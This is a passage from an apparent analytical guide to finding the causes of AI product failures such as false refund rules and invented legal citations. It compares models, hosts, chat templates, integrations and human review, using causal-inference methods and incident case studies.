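Some differences come from the chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into one long text and marks where each speaker's turn begins. If the template marks the turns wrongly, the model receives an input unlike those in its training, even though the deployer sent the right messages. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Kimi K2 called tools far less reliably on vLLM than on Moonshot's API, and advises using copies of the model with a newer chat template.

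Moonshot AI now publishes a wider set of checks. One confirms that the host enforces limits on temperature and similar settings. Another requires long mathematical answers, because shorter tests can miss faults in the model's working memory and damage from quantization. Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. Moonshot's own API scored 98.4% on the mathematics test with Kimi K2.6, which an analyst can use as a target for other hosts. Moonshot competes with these hosts and benefits when they look unreliable, but it has released most of the tests, so a host can run them and dispute the result. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

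### Sweep the setting, repeat the run, compare hosts

An analyst can test the settings and the service by resending the complete, unchanged input from a failed conversation, including the prompt and the retrieved passages. This keeps the rest of the integration fixed.

Before testing different temperatures, the analyst should confirm that the setting reaches the model, for example by asking for a random animal 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at temperature 1. If the answers are equally varied, some software layer is probably dropping or overriding the setting, and testing other temperatures would be uninformative.

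The next step is to send the failed input 100 times at each of several temperatures, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. Ten runs are too few, because a failure that occurs in 12% of replies has a 28% chance of not appearing in any of them. The analyst should count only replies that match the failure signature and record loops or garbled text separately, because an unusual temperature can cause those by itself.

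| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The false rule becomes rare as the temperature falls | Sampling contributes, and the model usually ranks the right answer higher |
| The false rule stays as common or becomes more common | Sampling alone doesn't explain it; the cause may be the model, its input or the service |
| The false rule appears on one host but not on another with the same weights and settings | The fault is probably in the first host's service |
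| The false rule is equally common on both hosts | The fault is probably in the model or its input |

If the model doesn't accept a temperature setting, repeated runs still help. If 98 of 100 replies contain the 60-day rule, unlucky sampling can't be the main explanation. If only three do, sampling may play a part, but the analyst can't measure how much. It's also worth changing the reasoning effort to see whether more reasoning prevents the failure. This doesn't show whether the fault came from the model or the prompt, because extra reasoning could overcome a false belief from training as easily as a misleading line in the prompt.

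When comparing hosts, the analyst should set the temperature and effort explicitly wherever the service allows it, because two hosts may have different defaults. The hosts should also be separate, because two companies that run the same version of vLLM can share a bug, which would look like a fault in the weights. Claude is available on Google Cloud in two forms, one that Google manages and one that Anthropic has managed since October 2026. Anthropic describes the second as its own API, reached through a Google Cloud account, so comparing it with the ordinary Claude API might mean testing the same service twice.

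## Check whether anyone reviewed the output

A chatbot's wrong answer usually reaches the customer at once, but many AI products write drafts that a person could check first. Missing review doesn't create a wrong output. It decides whether the wrong output becomes an incident:

incidents = outputs × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose the rail operator also uses a model to draft 10,000 email replies a month, and 2% of the drafts contain an error. If staff send them unread, 200 wrong replies reach customers. Checking every draft and catching 90% of the errors reduces that to 20. The share caught has to be calculated out of all errors, including those in drafts that nobody opens. If staff check a random 30% of drafts and catch 90% of the errors in those, they catch only 27% of all errors, and 146 wrong replies still go out.

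### How missing review distorts comparisons

Differences in review can make one model look unusually faulty. In the example below, companies use models A and B to write 100,000 drafts each, and each model makes errors in 2% of its drafts. Most of model A's customers don't check the drafts, while most of model B's do.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that nobody checks | 80,000 | 20,000 |
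| Drafts that staff check, catching 90% of errors | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Incidents from unchecked drafts | 1,600 | 400 |
| Incidents from checked drafts | 40 | 160 |
| Total incidents | 1,640 | 560 |

Model A appears in almost three times as many incidents as model B, although it is just as accurate. Even if it made half as many errors as model B, it would still have 820 incidents to model B's 560. This could easily happen with a cheap or free model, which may attract small companies that have no staff to check its output, and review would then be a confounder.

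Incident collections have the same bias. If two companies each produce 10,000 drafts and only one checks them, the other accounts for 200 of their 220 incidents, or 91%, with only half of the output. The companies that check have few recorded incidents, which can hide a fault in the model. A fourth ticket seller might use the suspect model without a single complaint because its staff delete the 60-day rule from every draft. An analyst who counted that company as a success would wrongly clear the model.

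### Similar incidents from different tools

Courts provide the largest public record of unchecked AI output. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

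The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. Lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had failed in their duty to make sure their filings were accurate.

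Courts often don't establish which tool produced the errors. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in the database. Only 117 named a tool. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 Claude, 6 Copilot and 5 Gemini, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product made for lawyers. In one appeal, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

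We can't rank the tools by these counts, because nobody knows how many filings each one helped to write. Tools with different names may also share a model, since a legal product can run on the same one as ChatGPT. The Claude and Gemini entries are therefore better evidence that the problem isn't confined to one developer's models.

Similar failures have occurred outside the courts. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report on the welfare system. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and cited academic works that don't exist. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) describes AI hallucinations in a report on AI by another consultancy, KPMG.

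In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, although the listed authors were real. A freelance writer had produced the list with AI for King Features, a company that sells articles to newspapers, and he acknowledged that he hadn't checked it. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also carried the supplement containing the list. An analyst should count the two newspapers as one case, though the writer, King Features and both newsrooms each missed a chance to review the list.

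### How often people check

Surveys suggest that organisations vary widely in how much AI output they review. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that staff reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said that staff checked a fifth of it or less.

Pan and colleagues found more human involvement in their study of working AI agents. Among 60 deployed systems, 68% ran for fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Of 31 systems whose builders answered a question about evaluation, 74% used human checks. But these figures don't measure how many outputs someone reviews. An agent may stop after four steps to ask for a missing date, and the person who supplies it may never read the final answer. Human checks can also mean testing during development.

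The interviews give a better idea of review in daily use. Some teams had an engineer or other expert approve each action the agent suggested. Two teams used a second model to score the agent's answers, sent the low-scoring ones to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. The share of errors these two teams catch depends heavily on whether the second model gives wrong answers low scores.

Most of these products leave time for a check, since only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed an immediate response. Lawyers normally have days to prepare a filing, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that they still give lack of time as a reason for not checking citations. Others rely on someone else to check. Thomson Reuters describes an immigration lawyer in New Mexico who hired a freelance attorney for research, received a brief with several invented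 cases and didn't check them.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The 90% in the example is probably optimistic for ordinary review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from scientific papers. Ordinary mistakes had left some titles unmatched even before language models became common, so they counted only the excess over that earlier rate as invented references. To measure the effect of journal review, they checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references. Authors, reviewers and editors had removed only about 15% of the invented references.

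They also estimated that 79% of non-existent citations got past the moderators of arXiv, a preprint server. Those moderators don't aim to check reference lists, so the figure reflects what general screening catches by accident. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) similarly concludes that peer review at computational linguistics conferences only partly filters out papers with invented references.

People can also miss an error because the AI's answer influences their own. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Reading mammograms is very different from checking refund emails, but the result is a reason to have reviewers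 look up the policy before they read the draft.

The catch rate also depends on the type of error and the type of check. Hicks explains that a database search can show that a cited case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument. Even a correction can miss this. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing were false, removed the quotation marks, and left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. An analyst should therefore ask for records of checks rather than the policy that requires them.

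Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases. It found 84.4% of the faulty citations, but only 52.8% of those with a wrong page number. Judging by its scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, even though roughly a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. In real filings with fewer errors, the proportion of false alarms would probably be higher, and lawyers might start to ignore the warnings.

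### Cause or safeguard

Researchers disagree about how to classify these incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts AI failures into six classes and treats *Mata v. Avianca* as a failure of verification. Bajaj writes that "the system design failed; the model behaved as models do." Models are well known to invent citations, so on this view the fault was the lack of a check between ChatGPT's output and the court.

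The opposing view is that the model's error remains the cause and review is only a safeguard, because the lawyers' failure to check would have done no harm without the invented cases. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues come close to this view. They point out that invented citations were extremely rare before generative AI and call on model providers to reduce them, but they also want courts and litigants to check citations better.

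We can't settle the dispute with the formula, because incidents fall to zero if either the error rate is zero or reviewers catch every error. Asking what each remedy would prevent is more useful.

Bajaj's remedy is to check every citation against a legal database before filing. This should work very well for cases that don't exist. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with database access found all of them. The check works whichever tool the lawyer used, and it is necessary even with a very good model. If a model invents 0.2% of its citations, and the errors are independent, a filing with 20 citations has about a 4% chance of containing at least one invented case (1 − 0.998²⁰). Courts have begun to favour this remedy. Texas has proposed that people who sign filings vouch for their citations, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a court rule that requires filers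 to verify that their authorities exist.

But a check at one firm doesn't help other firms. People who represent themselves often can't afford the commercial databases needed for a thorough check, and many don't know that a model can invent a case.

A better model helps these users without any effort from them. In the comparison of eight ChatGPT generations, Liu and colleagues found that early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o release 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 6.57%. Using that GPT-4o release instead of GPT-5.1 would have prevented 81% of GPT-5.1's invented citations in that test, far more than the 15% that disappeared before journal publication in Zhao and colleagues' study.

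Current models differ even more. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections they cited from memory, while GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. With a search tool, the 13 proprietary models in the test had rates at or near zero. That improvement came from the integration, so changing the integration is another option besides using a better model or adding a human check.

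Charlotin's recent figures may reflect such improvements. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely credits better models and tools. But more careful checking would produce the same decline, so the count alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

When several products fail alike, the model's error (or the error of whatever misled it) is a better candidate for the cause than a missing check, because a missing check can't produce a wrong answer. Checking is still the better remedy for a law firm that wants to avoid a fine next month. Bajaj's labels don't contradict this. In two incidents that involved invented legal advice or citations, Bajaj and a second annotator agreed that the model had hallucinated but classified the incidents by their consequence, so such labels aren't evidence that the model was sound.

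### Estimate the error rate and the catch rate separately

Incident counts alone can't separate the error rate from the rate at which reviewers catch errors. Twenty wrong replies among 10,000 could mean a 2% error rate with reviewers who catch 90% of errors, or a 0.2% error rate with no review. The analyst needs the outputs from before anyone corrected them. The harness may have logged them, or an email system may have saved them as drafts.

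The analyst should take a random sample of these drafts and have someone compare each with the current policy, without knowing which model wrote it or what reviewers did to it. The error rate is the share of drafts with an error. The analyst should then find the final version of each faulty draft to calculate the catch rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers corrected or stopped. If a reviewer only reworded an error, such as by changing "60 days" to "two months", it still got through.

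Estimating the catch rate takes a large sample because only the faulty drafts count toward it. At a 2% error rate, 2,000 drafts contain about 40 errors. If reviewers caught 30, the estimate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. Planting known errors in the review queue gives more data for less work. The planted errors should resemble real ones, and someone has to make sure that none of them reaches a customer.

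The analyst can compare companies by the error rate in drafts before review and the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If drafts from two models have similar error rates and only the catch rates differ, review explains the difference in incidents. If one model's drafts have a higher error rate before review, the analyst still has to find out whether the model, its service or the integration is responsible.

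Missing review also can't explain why errors share specific content. It may explain how the 60-day rule reached customers of three companies, but not why all three chatbots gave the same number. Similarly, if several unconnected law firms cited the same non-existent case, their failure to check would explain only why the citation reached the courts. As with the "Meridian Refund Desk", the shared name would suggest a common source, though not necessarily the model that wrote the filings. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of non-existent papers have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a search tool could now find a reference that an earlier model invented.

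However, weak review can make the remaining errors look more alike than the original ones. Staff who notice a refund period of 900 days may overlook one of 60, so even if the model invents many different periods, customers will see mostly the plausible ones. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, real researchers named in invented references tended to be prolific, with 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The models may prefer famous names, or people using the models may be slower to question them. Telling which would require seeing the references as the models first wrote them.

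## Compare products that differ in model or in integration

Once an analyst knows which products share a prompt, a search method or a default setting, the next step is to compare failure rates across many products, including those that work. If products built on the suspect model fail more often than products built on other models, the model may be the reason. But companies that chose the same model may also have chosen the same template, so the comparison has to account for shared templates.

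### The causal diagram

Epidemiologists use causal diagrams for this kind of problem. An arrow from X to Y means that X affects Y. The refund chatbots need four arrows:

- model → failure
- integration → failure
- starting point → model
- starting point → integration

The starting point is whatever the company built from, such as a framework, a tutorial or a cloud platform's template. Two routes connect the model to the failure. The analyst wants to measure the first, the direct arrow. The second goes backwards from the model to the starting point, then forwards through the integration to the failure. This "back-door path" correlates the model with the failure even if the model doesn't cause it.

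*An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) gives a rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl for choosing which factors to hold fixed. Together they must block every back-door path, and the suspected cause must not affect any of them. Comparing only products with the same integration blocks the path through the starting point. But if the companies adopted that integration because of the model they used, the comparison fails the second condition.

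The diagram works the same way in reverse, so an analyst who suspects the template has to hold the model fixed.

### How models and integrations come bundled

Software for building agents often has a default model. According to OpenAI's *Models*, its Agents SDK uses GPT-5.4 mini if the developer doesn't name a model. The SDK also turns reasoning off and asks for short answers, so companies that accept the default share those two settings as well as the model. The default is GPT-5.4 in Agno (Agno, *Why does my agent use gpt-5.4?*) and GPT-4o mini in the CrewAI framework (CrewAI, *Connect to any LLM*).

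The documentation for Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source framework, lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the default model for Python and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for TypeScript, both running on Amazon's Bedrock service. An older version of the documentation lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so two companies can use the same framework's defaults and still get different models.

A starter template can bundle a model with integration choices. Microsoft's guide to one of its chat templates describes an application with a prompt, an OpenAI model and a default of three search results. *Evaluating gpt-4o-mini vs. gpt-3.5-turbo for RAG applications* (Fox, 2025) reports that the most popular RAG sample for Microsoft's Azure cloud had kept GPT-3.5 Turbo as its default for two years.

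Early choices also tend to last. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source applications moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were retiring. In 94% of these changes, developers edited source code because they had written the model's name into it. Only 8% of the changes that named a new model switched providers. A company that started from a template with a Claude default may still use a Claude model years later, although Kim's sample leaves out applications that never changed models.

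These examples show how bundling happens, but not how many companies keep the defaults. OpenAI tells developers who care about the exact model to set it themselves, and Agno says to do so in production. Fox notes that many users of the Azure sample had already switched to newer models. The analyst needs to count how often the model and the template appear together in products.

### One hundred products

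Suppose the analyst finds 100 ticket sellers' chatbots and tests each for the 60-day rule. Fifty run on model A, and 40 of those use template K. The other 50 run on other models, and 10 of those use template K. The table shows how many fail.

| | With template K | Without template K | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 40 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Other models | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

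Products on model A fail 2.3 times as often as the others (42% / 18%), and someone who saw only the last column would probably blame the model. But half of the products with K fail whichever model they use, and so do a tenth of the products without it. Within each template group, the ratio is 1. Model A looks worse overall because 80% of its products use K, compared with 20% of the others:

Model A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

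Other models: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

The analyst can compare model A fairly with the other models by calculating one failure rate for each group, using the same mix of templates. Half of the 100 products use template K, so the adjusted failure rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% for both groups.

The same arithmetic can make a harmless template look like the cause. Suppose the 60-day rule comes from model A's training, so half of the products built on model A fail and a tenth of the others do, with or without K. Then 21 of the 50 products with K fail (40 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1), as do nine of the 50 without it. Products with K fail 2.3 times as often even though K has no effect, and only a comparison within each model would show that.

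The ratio of exactly 1 is uncertain because each comparison in the table depends on a group of only ten products. Among products with K, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 2.0. Combining both groups narrows it only to about 0.5 to 1.9, so model A could still nearly double the failure rate. The comparison also controls only for K. If model A is cheap and attracts companies with badly written refund policies, the analyst has to compare companies with similar policies too.

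A combined figure can also hide an interaction. Suppose half of the products with both model A and K failed, and a tenth of all the others did. Products with model A would then fail five times as often as those with other models when K was present, and equally often when it was absent. An average of the two ratios would be wrong for both groups. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found interactions of this kind in published results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. In six of nine tests, the gap between two harnesses depended on the model, even after correction for the number of tests. Two harnesses, Agentless and epam-ai-run, swapped ranks when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o.

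### When there is no overlap

Now suppose that all 50 products on model A use template K and none of the others do. The analyst finds 25 failures on model A and five on the other models, which gives a ratio of 5. A faulty template, a faulty model, or a fault that occurs only when the two are combined would produce this result. A regression can't separate these explanations because the model and template columns in the analyst's spreadsheet are identical. Surveying another 100 products with the same pattern would make the ratio more precise but wouldn't help identify its cause.

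If ten of the products on other models used K, the analyst could compare models among the products that use K. But this wouldn't show how model A behaves without K.

Epidemiologists call the missing requirement positivity. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* defines it as a non-zero probability of each exposure within every group the researcher compares. *The Role of Ambient Ozone in Epidemiologic Studies of Heat-Related Mortality* gives an example. If a data set has no cold days with high ozone, it can't show what difference temperature makes when ozone is high.

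The remedy depends on why the cases are missing. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that are absent by chance from combinations that can't exist. If some companies use K with another model but the analyst hasn't found them, a wider search may help. If K works only with model A, someone will have to adapt K to another model and run a controlled test.

Overlap can be scarce even in a large public record. Of the 134 SWE-bench Verified entries that Liu and colleagues examined, 54% had no single usable model label. The other 61 entries covered 34 harnesses and 30 models, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations. That alone doesn't prove bundling, because 61 entries could fill at most 61 combinations, but Liu and colleagues do note that teams choose the harness and the model together.

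Estimating both effects at once required using 20 combinations that linked ten harnesses with seven models. The estimated effects spanned 37.6 percentage points across harnesses and 47.9 across models. These figures apply mainly to models that several teams had built on, and they may also reflect how much work each team put in. Likewise, if an analyst drops the ticket sellers that have no comparable counterpart, the result describes only the companies that remain.

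### Adjusting for the wrong thing

Holding the template fixed can hide an effect of the model if the model's behaviour led companies to adopt the template. Suppose model A kept answering refund questions with "it depends". Customers complained, so companies on model A adopted template K because its sample answer was definite (a full refund within 60 days). The diagram now has an arrow from the model to the template, and K is a mediator, a step through which the model affects the outcome.

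The 100 products could produce the same table as before, but the ratio of 1 within each template group now leaves out the way model A increased failures. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the ratio of 2.3 is the better estimate of the total effect of choosing model A. Deleting the false sentence from the template would still fix the chatbots, but the model's vagueness explains why so many companies installed that sentence.

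The analyst can't tell from the table which account is true. The analyst has to ask the engineers why they adopted K, and check their records to see whether they adopted it before or after choosing the model.

Medical researchers face the same problem. As *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* explains, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, so a study that holds diabetes fixed leaves out one of the ways obesity causes death. It cites a review that judged 34 of 97 studies "possibly over-adjusted" for this reason.

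*The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains that when one factor affects another, their effects need separate calculations. Putting every factor into one regression and reading off all the effects can therefore fail, yet *Not always towards the null* cites a review in which about seven in ten studies of multiple risk factors had done this. If template K preselects model A, the analyst has to hold K fixed to measure the model's effect. But holding the model fixed would hide part of K's effect, because K also does harm by bringing in a faulty model. The analyst might correctly find K's wording harmless and miss that K put many companies on model A.

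Changes that companies make after a failure can also distort the comparison. After complaints, an airline may add "never promise a 60-day refund" to its prompt. An analyst who compares only products without that line would exclude many of the products that had failed. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises, as a general rule, against adjusting for anything that follows the suspected cause. The analyst should at least use the chatbots' prompts and settings from before the first complaint.

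None of these adjustments can make up for not knowing how many products of each kind exist, which a collection of public incidents doesn't show. In the 100-product example, 21 of the 30 failing products use model A. With 50 products on each side, the failure rates are 42% for model A and 18% for other models. But if the market had 140 products on model A and 60 on other models, the same 30 failures would give a rate of 15% for both. Three incidents from a news search are even less informative, and we can't calculate a rate from them.

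### What a pair of products can show

An analyst who can't survey a whole market may still find two products that share a model or an integration. Comparing products that differ in both does little to show which one causes a fault. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) makes the same point about studies of coding agents, where researchers can't tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from the harness or the model if both vary.

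Pairs of products that share a model are easy to find. To compare models within the same integration, the analyst can look for a product that lets customers choose the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that nine of 13 enterprise agents support this. But the vendor may change the prompt or settings along with the model, so the analyst has to check that the rest of the product stays the same.

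If two products on the same model and service behave differently, their integrations or inputs probably contribute to the difference. For example, SWE-bench entries that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 issues across nine harnesses. Even with one harness, epam-ai-run, three entries from different dates solved 198, 277 and 314. Such gaps don't rule out a model fault, because a good integration can compensate for one.

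If both products fail, the model is more likely to be the cause. But the question may be hard for any system, or both companies may have bought their retrieval system from the same vendor.

When two products with the same integration and different models fail alike, the integration is a more likely cause than the models. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks. In OpenHands-SDK, Qwen accepted plausible but wrong solutions six times and MiniMax eight times. The researchers recorded no such failures in the other two harnesses, Goose and OpenCode.

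Vats and Golev conclude that the failure patterns are largely independent of the model, but some of their counts differ between models. In Goose, MiniMax ran out of turns eight times and Qwen once. Different models can make the same mistake without a shared integration, as they did in the multiple-choice tests, so a matching failure doesn't prove that the integration is at fault.

Similar overall scores can hide different behaviour. Fox tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini in the Azure sample with 200 questions about Fox's own blog. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed a check for support in the retrieved documents on 97% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini on 95%. Almost all of GPT-4o mini's low-scoring answers were versions of "I don't know", but an analyst who looked only at the scores would have concluded that it invented slightly more than the older model.

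A single pair can also mislead by chance. In the 100-product example, two products that both use K, one on model A and one on another model, each have a 50% chance of failing. Exactly one fails in half of such pairs (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), which makes the models seem to differ when they don't. If two products both run on model A and only one uses K, the one with K is five times as likely to fail. But it is the only one to fail in just 45% of such pairs (0.5 × 0.9), and neither fails in another 45%.

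Combining the two kinds of pair helps. If the rule appears with K on several models and rarely appears on model A without K, the template is the best explanation. If it appears only when model A is used with K, the failure probably depends on both. Even then, the companies have different documents and customers, and only a controlled test can hold these constant.

### Root causes and coupling factors

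A nuclear reactor's backup pumps offer little protection if one problem can disable them all, so engineers study common-cause failures, in which several components fail for the same reason. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a guide to modelling these failures, NUREG/CR-5485, in 1998.

The guide separates the root cause of a failure, which is the basic reason a component fails, from the coupling factor, which is the shared property that exposes several components to that cause. If damp air corrodes two pumps in the same room, corrosion is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling factor. Moving one pump to a dry room would prevent the joint failure, even if the other pump still corroded.

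In the 100-product example, the root cause is the false sentence in K's sample answer, and the coupling factor is the template that 50 products share. A tenth of the products without K also fail. At that rate, five of the 50 products with K would have failed anyway, so K accounts for about 20 of their 25 failures. The same sentence in one company's private prompt would be the same root cause, but it would affect only that company's product.

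A model fault can spread through an integration practice. Suppose the 60-day rule comes from model A's training and K preselects model A. The root cause is then in the weights, and every product that uses the model is exposed. K's default adds to the spread by supplying model A to companies that might have chosen another model. K's maintainers can't correct the weights, but they can limit the spread by changing the default.

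Engineers also have to decide which components to group together. A later NRC report describes a common-cause group as components with a high potential to fail together, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It warns that modelling uncertainties can lead engineers to overestimate that potential, and it lists the choice of groups as an area that needs revised guidance. For the chatbots, the group could be the 50 products with K, the 50 on model A or the 60 with either. If K's sentence is the root cause, the largest group would wrongly include ten products on model A without K.

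The group of 50 also includes 25 products that use K and haven't failed. They contain the same false sentence, so their companies need the warning too.

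## Use the dates of changes

Companies have different documents and customers, which complicates comparisons between their products. Comparing a product with itself before and after a change avoids much of this problem. If the airline's chatbot quoted the right refund terms until 3 May and the false rule from 4 May, the cause is probably something that changed around 4 May rather than a policy page that has been online for three years. If the rail operator's chatbot went wrong in the same week, the analyst can look for a change that affected both.

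### How a model update, a framework release and a prompt edit differ

Some developers replace the model behind an unchanged name, as Google did when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to a newer model. Products that use the name then change at almost the same time, whatever framework they run on. A framework release spreads more slowly because each company installs it when it chooses.

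| Change | Products affected | When failures start |
|---|---|---|
| New model behind an old name | All that use the name, on any framework | Within hours or days of each other |
| New model under a new name | Those whose companies switch | On each company's switching date |
| Framework release | Those that install it, on any model | On each company's installation date |
| Prompt edit | Usually one | On the day the edit goes live |

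Failures should also stop when a company undoes the change. If four companies return to the old framework version on different dates and each company's chatbot recovers the day it does so, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

A model update tends to change behaviour unrelated to the failure, and these changes can reveal an unannounced update. In *Claude Code EAP Report*, Christie (2026) analysed 2,837 tasks that one user gave Anthropic's coding tool before and after switching from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Average output rose from 933 to 2,293 tokens (words or word fragments), and tool calls per task rose from 8.9 to 12.9. But only 21 of 529 statistical comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and higher reasoning effort can also lengthen output.

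### Difference in differences

Suppose 20 ticket sellers' chatbots use the same orchestration framework, and all 20 companies install its May release. In the same month, ten of the companies also move to a new version of their model, while the other ten keep the old one. The analyst measures how often the chatbots in each group give a false refund rule.

| Products | April | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
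| Model updated | 4% | 10% | +6 points |
| Model unchanged | 4% | 7% | +3 points |

Someone who looked only at the updated products would blame the model for six points. Someone who started from the framework release would see all 20 chatbots get worse by an average of 4.5 points and might blame the framework for all of it. The second row shows how much failures rose without a model update, so the analyst subtracts it:

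(10 − 4) − (7 − 4) = 3 percentage points

The model update accounts for three points in this difference-in-differences estimate. The other three come from something that affected both groups, possibly the framework release or a busy holiday season with harder questions.

The estimate assumes that both groups' failure rates would have changed in the same way if nobody had updated the model. We can't observe that directly, but the assumption is more believable if the two rates rose and fell together from January to April. It would still be wrong if the ten companies that updated had also launched complicated new fares in May.

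The starting rates also matter. Both groups began at 4% here. If the updated group had begun at 8%, the analyst would have to decide whether the shared cause adds three percentage points, which predicts 11%, or multiplies failures by 1.75, which predicts 14%. Two months of data aren't enough to tell which is right.

Even with 1,000 conversations per group in each month, the 95% confidence interval for the three points runs from roughly zero to six, and it would be wider if most failures came from a few companies. No product in this comparison combined the new model with the old framework version, so some or all of the three points may come from an interaction between the new model and the new release.

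### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become less intelligent, and later that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes outside the weights, although a worse model could have prompted similar complaints.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
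|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort. It told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default.

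The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. A cache makes these repeated requests cheaper, but the cached text expires when a session is idle. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The code instead deleted it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the code deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

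The length limit was meant for Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. It capped text between tool calls at 25 words and, for most tasks, the final reply at 100. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 had been available since February, so the drop can't be peculiar to the new model.

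The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (an assistant for office work). According to Anthropic, they did not affect its API. Other companies build products with the SDK, so some of those products could have developed the same faults as Claude Code. People would naturally have suspected the Claude models that the products shared.

Anthropic had trouble reproducing the problem. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and the first reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in recent ones, and he had 11 open as he wrote.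 A tester who starts a new session for each task would never trigger the bug.

Two unrelated experiments also made the cause harder to find. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages for its own staff. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Finding the cause took more than a week.

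### OpenAI's goblins

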